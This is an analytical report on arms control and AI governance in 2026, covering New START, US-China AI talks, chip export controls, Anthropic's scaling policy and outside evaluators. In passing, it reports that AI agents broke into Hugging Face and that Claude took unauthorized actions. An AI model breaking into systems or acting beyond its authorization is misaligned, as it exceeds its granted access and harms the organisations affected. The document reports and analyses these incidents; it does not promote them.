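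New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. American and Russian officials meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed that new talks should start soon. Axios reported that they had discussed an informal arrangement to observe the limits for at least six months, but the Kremlin said any extension had to be formal. Later that month, American diplomats met the Russians in Geneva and planned to meet the Chinese the next day.

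The three countries' conditions made a wider treaty very hard to start. The United States wanted China to join, China wanted deep American and Russian cuts first, and Russia wanted Britain and France included.

The two sides had made little visible progress by the autumn. On 20 October the Kremlin's spokesman called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous and complained again that Washington had ignored Putin's offer, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Trump had said the day before that he was ready to discuss denuclearisation with Putin and Xi Jinping. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three governments were also discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty covering all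 nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

The three leaders met in Shenzhen that month. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The same three governments, with Britain and France, made that declaration in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Repeating it is weak evidence that any of them will drop a condition.

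### The legal duty to negotiate in good faith

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges all three countries to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and an early end to the nuclear arms race. The treaty does not define good faith, so lawyers rely on rulings from other disputes.

In the Lake Lanoux case of 1957, Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from a lake in the Pyrenees that fed a river flowing into Spain. The arbitrators held that France did not need Spain's consent. They also said that a state can breach a duty to negotiate by breaking off talks without justification, delaying them abnormally, ignoring agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals and interests.

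The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that negotiations must be meaningful, and that they are not when a party insists on its own position without contemplating any change to it. The ruling came in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases, which concerned the seabed boundaries between West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court unanimously read Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a duty to hold disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. But that opinion was advisory, and the nuclear powers have not accepted that it obliges them to reach a result by any particular date.

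North Macedonia's case against Greece shows how hard bad faith is to prove. The two countries agreed in 1995 to negotiate over North Macedonia's name, and Greece later accused North Macedonia of negotiating in bad faith. In 2011 the International Court of Justice held that sixteen years without agreement did not establish a breach by either side. Greece did not meet its burden of proof, partly because North Macedonia had shown some openness to other names.

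By these standards, the United States probably broke no duty when it left the INF Treaty. The treaty allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Also wanting to be free to counter China would not have affected that right. Not using the treaty's commission might count as ignoring agreed procedures, but Washington could reply that Russia had refused for years to answer questions about its tests.

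New START did not oblige anyone to extend it, and both governments changed their positions in 2020, so a charge of bad faith against either would probably fail under the Greek ruling. Russia's suspension in 2023 is harder to defend, because the treaty contained no right to suspend, and the United States called the step legally invalid. Washington did not respond to Putin's offer, but it was proposing wider talks at the time, which weakens the case for calling its silence abnormal delay.

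China is the most vulnerable under the North Sea test because it refuses even to begin negotiations on its arsenal. But Article VI does not specify which countries must meet or who must cut first. China can also point to its proposal for a no-first-use treaty among the five recognised nuclear powers.

No court is likely to settle these questions. The United States, Russia and China do not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Britain does, but when the Marshall Islands sued it over Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Court dismissed the case in 2016 on its president's casting vote, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the case began. The rulings are also based on conduct, which is only partly a guide to motive. A government that wants talks to fail can satisfy most of the tests by attending meetings and occasionally revising its proposals.

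## US-China talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

China will not negotiate over its nuclear arsenal until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, but it has attached no such condition to talks about AI. The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI at a series of meetings since November 2023. They have agreed to keep talking, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither has accepted a limit on the AI systems its companies build.

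### Frontier AI, compute and export controls

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build most of them, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are their main foreign rivals. A developer trains such a system by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, often tens of thousands of them. It then needs more chips to run the finished system for customers. Compute is the processing power these chips supply. A company can buy chips or rent time on them over the internet, from a data centre that may be in another country.

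Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best AI chips, so the US government has a large say in who gets them. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a government licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. In practice the United States bans these sales, though it has licensed some less advanced chips. The resulting shortage has hurt Chinese AI companies. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top AI companies complain openly about their lack of computing power, and that some think they may never catch up.

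### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi Jinping held the first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023 in Woodside, California. Xi seemed serious about wanting an emergency line between the two capitals, and the leaders authorised further talks between officials.

Those officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed this as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, which Beijing saw as another American attempt to hold China back. The two sides issued no joint statement.

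Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a technology as "a trap". He also thinks they found talk of runaway AI abstract, because Chinese companies were concentrating on practical uses such as manufacturing and robotics. Remler, who was in Geneva, doubts that China is uninterested in the most powerful systems and believes it is behind because it lacks chips. If he is right, the Chinese delegation was asking for what its companies most needed. Both men worked for the American side, and a Chinese participant might remember the meeting differently.

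The Chinese delegation came to Geneva while the export controls were in force, so it had not made relief from them a precondition. Its complaint about the controls was a linked grievance, an objection that a party raises in talks about something else without making the talks depend on it. Such a grievance can still use up a meeting's time, as this one did.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The promise required little of either government, because neither had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and the leaders agreed on no way to check compliance. But China made the promise without any relief from the chip controls, which suggests that it could set its grievance aside when an agreement required little of it.

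### The summits of 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. Trump and Xi then discussed AI at three summits in seven months.

| Meeting | In the governments' published accounts | Only in officials' remarks |
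|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | A "protocol" to keep advanced models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, with a further exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | Xi's liking for the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | Chinese account: more cooperation on AI, which must stay under human control | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" |

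The two governments described the May agreement differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices to stop non-state actors from obtaining AI models, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the ministry's spokesman spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention non-state actors.

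The first session took place in September, shortly before the Washington summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. This setting made it easy to mix AI safety with tariffs and chips. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column written before the session, argued for keeping them apart so that neither government could trade chip access for promises about safety.

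The two governments' written accounts of the Washington summit were closer to each other. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. China announced both as well, but used the term "artificial intelligence." Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The lack of detail matters more than the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would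 have to tell the other.

On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue, although the two sides had agreed in September to hold another exchange by November.

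American officials have repeatedly described more agreement than either government has put in writing. They may be reporting private conversations accurately, and Beijing may be slower to publish. But China could easily deny a promise that appears only in interviews with American officials, so the commitment on military decisions deserves little weight until China confirms it.

### What each side wants first

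The closest thing to a Chinese precondition appeared around the beginning of September 2026, in a post from the state broadcaster CCTV. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes a translation and says observers widely took the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the coming talks. Its first principle was that both sides should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and its second was that the United States could raise rules only after showing that they bound American companies just as firmly. The post said that Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish the rules they use and make them accept outside audits before asking China to restrict models or disclose their risks.

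The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has already done most of this. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The federal government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, while leaving Chinese open models unrestricted. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. This reading is generous, because the federal system for approving new models was still secret and the audits were more than a year away. Beijing could reasonably say that it could not judge whether the American rules worked.

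However, the Chinese condition is fairly mild by Malhotra's two criteria, because Washington can meet it and publishing its rules would do little to reduce the American lead or weaken the American position in later talks. The condition is also one-sided. According to the research group Concordia AI, only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety test results alongside a release over the previous year. If the Chinese government wanted disclosure for its own sake, it could start with its own country's developers.

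The condition also did not stop the dialogue. Chinese officials attended the September session a few weeks later, before the United States had published its approval rules or any audits had begun. The post may have been an opening position, or Beijing may have meant the condition to apply only to binding rules. The second possibility is untested because the two governments have not yet tried to negotiate such rules.

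The post reflected a fear that safety talks would become another means of containing China. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, warned of this directly. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control, but in the same speech he objected to "overstretching the national security concept". Other Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing. They argued that China was gaining the upper hand, having formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026).

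On 8 September Bessent rejected pausing AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had recently asked the government to support an international effort to slow down. Taken literally, Bessent's objection could be removed if China agreed to pause. Trump gave a different reason on 26 September, after Xi's visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports him saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" because it leads China by at least a year and intends to keep that lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added.

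No Chinese promise of restraint could answer Trump's objection, just as Russia could not have answered Bolton's complaints about the INF Treaty by destroying its missiles. Trump's remarks therefore make Bessent's explanation less convincing. But he was speaking to reporters outside the White House, and two months later he was talking about guardrails, so his view may not be settled. Beijing could test Bessent's explanation by offering to pause if the United States did, but it has not.

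Washington has its own related grievance about distillation, in which a company collects large numbers of answers from a rival's model and trains a cheaper model to imitate them. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of doing this on an industrial scale, and in September the government issued a security warning about it. Washington has not made ending distillation a condition of talks.

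### Doubts about going further

Several American specialists doubt that the two countries can agree on much more. Before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they regarded AI as a race with a single winner. The Los Angeles Times suggested that China could get easier terms by presenting itself as the weaker party, as Washington now believes it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. China makes a similar argument about its smaller nuclear arsenal.

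Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. In his view, quoted by VOA, the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe that it can catch up. Neither side then has much reason to freeze the contest. The size of the gap is itself in dispute. Trump put it at a year or more, while Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese models trailed by only about 3% on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year. (The percentage depends heavily on the choice of tests, and a small difference in scores can conceal a large one in ability.)

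James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects the comparison with arms control for now. He argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms-control negotiations need. He would begin with standards and guidelines. The test ban talks partly support his point about data, since negotiators argued for years over faulty earthquake counts, but the talks also show that better data may not bring agreement.

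### Two readings of the export controls

On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a new rule on remote access to American chips. Earlier controls had covered the chips but not remote access to them, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of compute. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, its existing chips can need authorisation too. The rule also requires a licence to ship certain advanced computing items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

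The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Developers train frontier systems on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule will also affect much smaller projects. This partly supports Beijing's complaint that Washington is restricting competition as well as dangerous technology, though a higher limit would have been easier to evade by dividing the work among unconnected data centres.

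The American chip controls can be read as leverage. A government using controls this way should state its terms for lifting them, and lift them when the other side meets those terms. American chip policy has sometimes looked like this. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that in late 2025 Trump and Xi reached a one-year deal that partly rolled back trade and technology controls. China had leverage too, because it had restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need.

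But that bargain concerned trade, and the reports of the 2026 summits mention no American offer to relax chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. The November rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from evading existing restrictions, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) names nothing that China could do to have the rule lifted. After the summit Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. He also conceded that China would then make its own, so whatever leverage the controls provide will shrink with time.

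The alternative reading is that the controls are unilateral action and the friendly talks discourage China from retaliating. The timing fits, since the rule was due for official publication on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent, who leads the AI talks, also pushed the rule through, according to a Politico report relayed in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China's response was restrained: its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi also met Trump at the airport and hugged him two days after the rule appeared.

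This reading has two problems. A government that wanted the summit to protect its policy would have done better to publish the rule afterwards, because publishing it first gave Xi a reason to cancel. The United States has also been tightening chip controls since 2022, including during long periods without AI talks, so it has not needed talks as cover. China may also be using the meetings to protect itself. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judges that Beijing hoped the meetings would forestall new tariffs and export controls and buy it time. If so, the November rule shows that this protection was limited.

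Domestic politics explains the timing better than either reading. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned a week earlier after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. The Chinese executive had previously led a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Tang (2026) in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Trump's cabinet was divided, with the commerce secretary favouring chip sales and Bessent taking a harder line. Rush Doshi, a China adviser to Biden, thinks the controversy over Huang drove the rule. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, blames political pressure and rivalry between departments. Their similar explanations are more persuasive because the two men have little reason to agree.

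This explanation also implies a problem for any future bargain over chips. The House has passed a bill to put remote access to chips under export controls, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for sales to China. If Trump promised Xi more chips in exchange for restraint on AI, Congress might overrule him, or a successor might reverse the policy. China would face the same commitment problem as Iran did after the 2015 nuclear agreement.

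### What the talks have gained

Talking without preconditions has at least allowed the two governments to meet. If China had insisted on an end to the chip controls first, or the United States on an end to distillation, the September session probably would not have happened. Similarly, there were no full American talks with Iran while Washington insisted on a halt to enrichment. Official approval also matters because Chinese experts need a "green light from the top" before they can say much, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution.

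The meetings can also reveal what the other side is doing. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, makes this case in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026). She wants the United States to learn where China is heading with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. Her openness about this aim helps to explain Chinese caution. The transparency-security trade-off arises again here, before anyone has proposed an inspection.

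The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and they would have to protect any secrets in the reports. Triolo would expect a warning whenever an AI agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved nearly 700 agents, would call for a warning by Triolo's standard but might not by Chan's.

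The talks have produced less on the development of AI. The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for September: an emergency channel, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on slowing development, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement about the risks. The governments agreed to the channel and to another exchange of views. They did not define a security threat or mention slowing development, and companies in both countries remained free to build larger systems. Without an agreed definition, each government can still describe its own restrictions as security measures and the other's as competition.

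Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The public comment period on the chip rule closes nine days later.

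## AI companies that make restraint depend on rivals

Bessent argues that the United States cannot pause AI because China will not, and some AI companies make a similar argument. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down without government rules. A company in this position may promise to slow down if its rivals do.

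Such an offer can be sincere. To illustrate, suppose a company scores 4 points if it and its rival both slow down, 3 if only the rival does, 2 if neither does and 1 if it slows down alone. If p is the probability that the rival will slow down, then slowing down is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Slowing down is better only if p is above 50%.

Having more rivals makes the condition harder to meet. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is only 41% (0.8⁴). If a single racing rival is enough to undo the benefit of slowing down, a company that sincerely prefers a slower race will keep racing. But a company that wants to race can make the same promise without expecting to have to slow down, as long as it thinks at least one competitor will refuse.

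### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise did not depend on what other developers did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

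Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in an announcement the same day. First, tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Third, one company might not be able to build the strictest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

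Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had a reason to pause if it could not build the safeguards. It now argued that pausing while rivals continued could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

An appendix sets out when the company would still hold back on "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument,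 it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. Anthropic also decides for itself which case applies, and concedes that it will often lack the information to know. The promise to delay while in the lead is more generous because it requires nothing from anyone in return. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in its July revision of the policy.

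Critics objected that if Anthropic had meant its original promise to depend on rivals, it could have said so in 2023. The physicist Max Tegmark blamed AI companies for creating the race they now cite. He told Axios, as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, that the race might not have escalated if the companies had "pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law". This criticism applies less to Anthropic than to some of its competitors, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop American states from regulating AI.

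If Anthropic had ever had to keep its original promise, doing so would have shown that it was willing to make sacrifices for restraint. Changing the policy early was more candid than breaking it later, but it meant that outsiders never saw whether the company would make those sacrifices. They did learn that the company could withdraw the promise when keeping it became inconvenient, and they should discount its later promises accordingly.

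### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 AI company employees appealed to the government in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which also asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders had signed too. The letter is weak evidence about the companies because a signature did not bind any of them to slow down. Employees also risked less by signing a letter that their own managers supported.

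Anthropic and OpenAI had already slowed some work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before going back. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called such changes a good first step but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

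On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

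Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators. This does not slow development, and the steps that would still depend on competitors and governments. But evaluators could make those steps easier, because a company that can see whether its rivals are keeping their promises has less reason to race as a precaution. The offer was also a more credible signal than asking others to act. A company that planned to cut corners would be admitting the people best placed to expose it, as would a state that planned to cheat on a treaty and accepted inspections on its own territory.

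Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei but promised nothing specific.

### What the evaluators may see

Altman's promise committed him to little when he made it, because nobody had yet defined employee-level access. The negotiations that followed are better evidence of whether the offer was genuine. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with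 four firms* quotes its promise of "deep access". The blogger thezvi describes the terms in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, a nonprofit, with six staff inside the company | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Length | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Short pilots: four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
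| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records for each agreed task; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Limits on which staff the evaluators can talk to |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings; narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | Varies; Apollo will publish two reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
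| Checks on whether the company follows its own safety rules | Yes | Not in the first phase |

Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to what it promised, at least with METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and SecureBio, which is reviewing its work on chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish. Both companies also choose their own evaluators.

thezvi welcomed OpenAI's agreements but judged that they fell well short of Altman's pledge. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, for example, and got a study of one large training run. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Balesni may have a grievance, but the published terms support the complaint. OpenAI describes them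 as a first phase, so it could still keep the full promise.

It is also unclear how freely OpenAI acted. It linked the agreements to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments. California sued it over safety failures around the same time. thezvi thinks nobody was forcing the company, while ITPro attributes the agreements to political pressure. If ITPro is right, we can infer less from them about what OpenAI wants, because a reluctant company would probably have signed them too.

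### A six-week delay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier AI companies and described what Anthropic would do without one. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on new capabilities to areas such as alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

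This six-week delay did not depend on rivals, and it could put the company at a competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and decides when its safeguards are ready. The company also kept releasing products, so the delay cost it few immediate sales. Its shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose about 7% the morning the news broke, though index funds were buying the stock that day anyway.

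The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before the share sale. In it, the company told investors that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, which scorns the announcement, accepts that something in the schedule changed. The prospectus cannot show why it changed, and a company might present as caution a delay that it also needed for other reasons.

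Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research, other than safety research, to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that AI self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, to reach the decisive stage. Six waits would then add 12 weeks.

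Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will therefore wait 14 days on its own, and the other 46 to 76 only if its competitors must do the same. This condition could be sincere, because the longer wait would hurt Anthropic much more if it acted alone. But the 14-day wait is weak evidence of sincerity, because it is short and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

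### An excuse for racing?

Before the September essay, critics already suspected Anthropic of using its rivals as an excuse. In June, when Anthropic discussed a coordinated pause, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the idea a "cost-free piece of rhetoric", according to The Executive Brief. He thought the company did not really want to pause and was pointing to the "least cautious actors" to justify rushing ahead. Tech Trenches called the idea "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one competitor would always refuse.

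Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. This is a reasonable argument against leaving the field for good, but it is less persuasive against a limited delay, since Anthropic has delayed pretraining and, by Amodei's account, held back its Mythos model from February to June, losing much of its lead. Amodei also concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and that a company that isn't ahead can still influence its competitors' safety practices, though less strongly.

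For a conditional promise to be sincere, the company must also want the result if everyone else agrees. Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A worldwide pause would remove that worry but not his two other reasons, which are AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Until he does, his support for a slower pace is more credible than any suggestion that Anthropic would stop if others did.

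Others suspect that the companies want rules that protect their position. The economist Luis Garicano argued in June that they fear "open weights" models, which anyone can download and run, because these threaten the leading developers' profits. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this suspicion. But strict rules on the most capable models could still stop a competitor from giving one away, which would benefit Anthropic whatever its motives.

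### Chip controls and cooperation with China

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". thezvi reports that he backs three bills on chips, and Diario TI reports that he wants limits on Chinese access to remote data centres. These positions are compatible if the controls are meant to make Chinese agreement less necessary. Slowing Chinese developers would give American developers time to be careful without losing their lead. Amodei estimates that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay would use up at least 12–23% of it.

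The combination is less attractive as an offer to Beijing. China would have to cooperate while accepting a lasting shortage of chips, and Amodei's summary of his plan includes no relief in return. Beijing already suspects that American safety proposals are meant to contain China, and this one comes from a company that competes with Chinese AI companies.

Anthropic also gives up little by supporting the controls, since it buys AI chips rather than selling them and gains when Chinese competitors have fewer. A company would support them whether it feared authoritarian AI or only wanted less competition. The controls do not slow OpenAI or Google, so they cannot by themselves give Anthropic the lead that its policy requires before it promises to delay. Anthropic could show its motives more clearly by stating which Chinese limits, and which means of checking them, would persuade it to support easing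 the controls.

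## Verification terms in an AI agreement

If Washington or Anthropic did name the Chinese limits that would satisfy them, they would also have to say how anyone could check those limits. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have proposed such checks to the other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangements of September 2026 include neither verification nor enforcement. In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), but that would be far less intrusive than admitting a rival's inspectors. The demands below therefore come mostly from researchers. Either government could adopt them as terms of an agreement or as conditions for opening talks.

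### What inspectors would have to know

A limit on frontier AI would probably apply to large training runs, because these need physical things that inspectors can count. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of computation and let a joint body monitor it. Even for this agreement, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, which data centres hold them and what the chips are doing. They would also have to watch research, since a better training method can produce the same system with fewer chips.

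Chips are the easiest of these to track. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. A big data centre is also hard to hide because of its size and power use. A finished model is harder to track because it is a file that anyone with access can copy.

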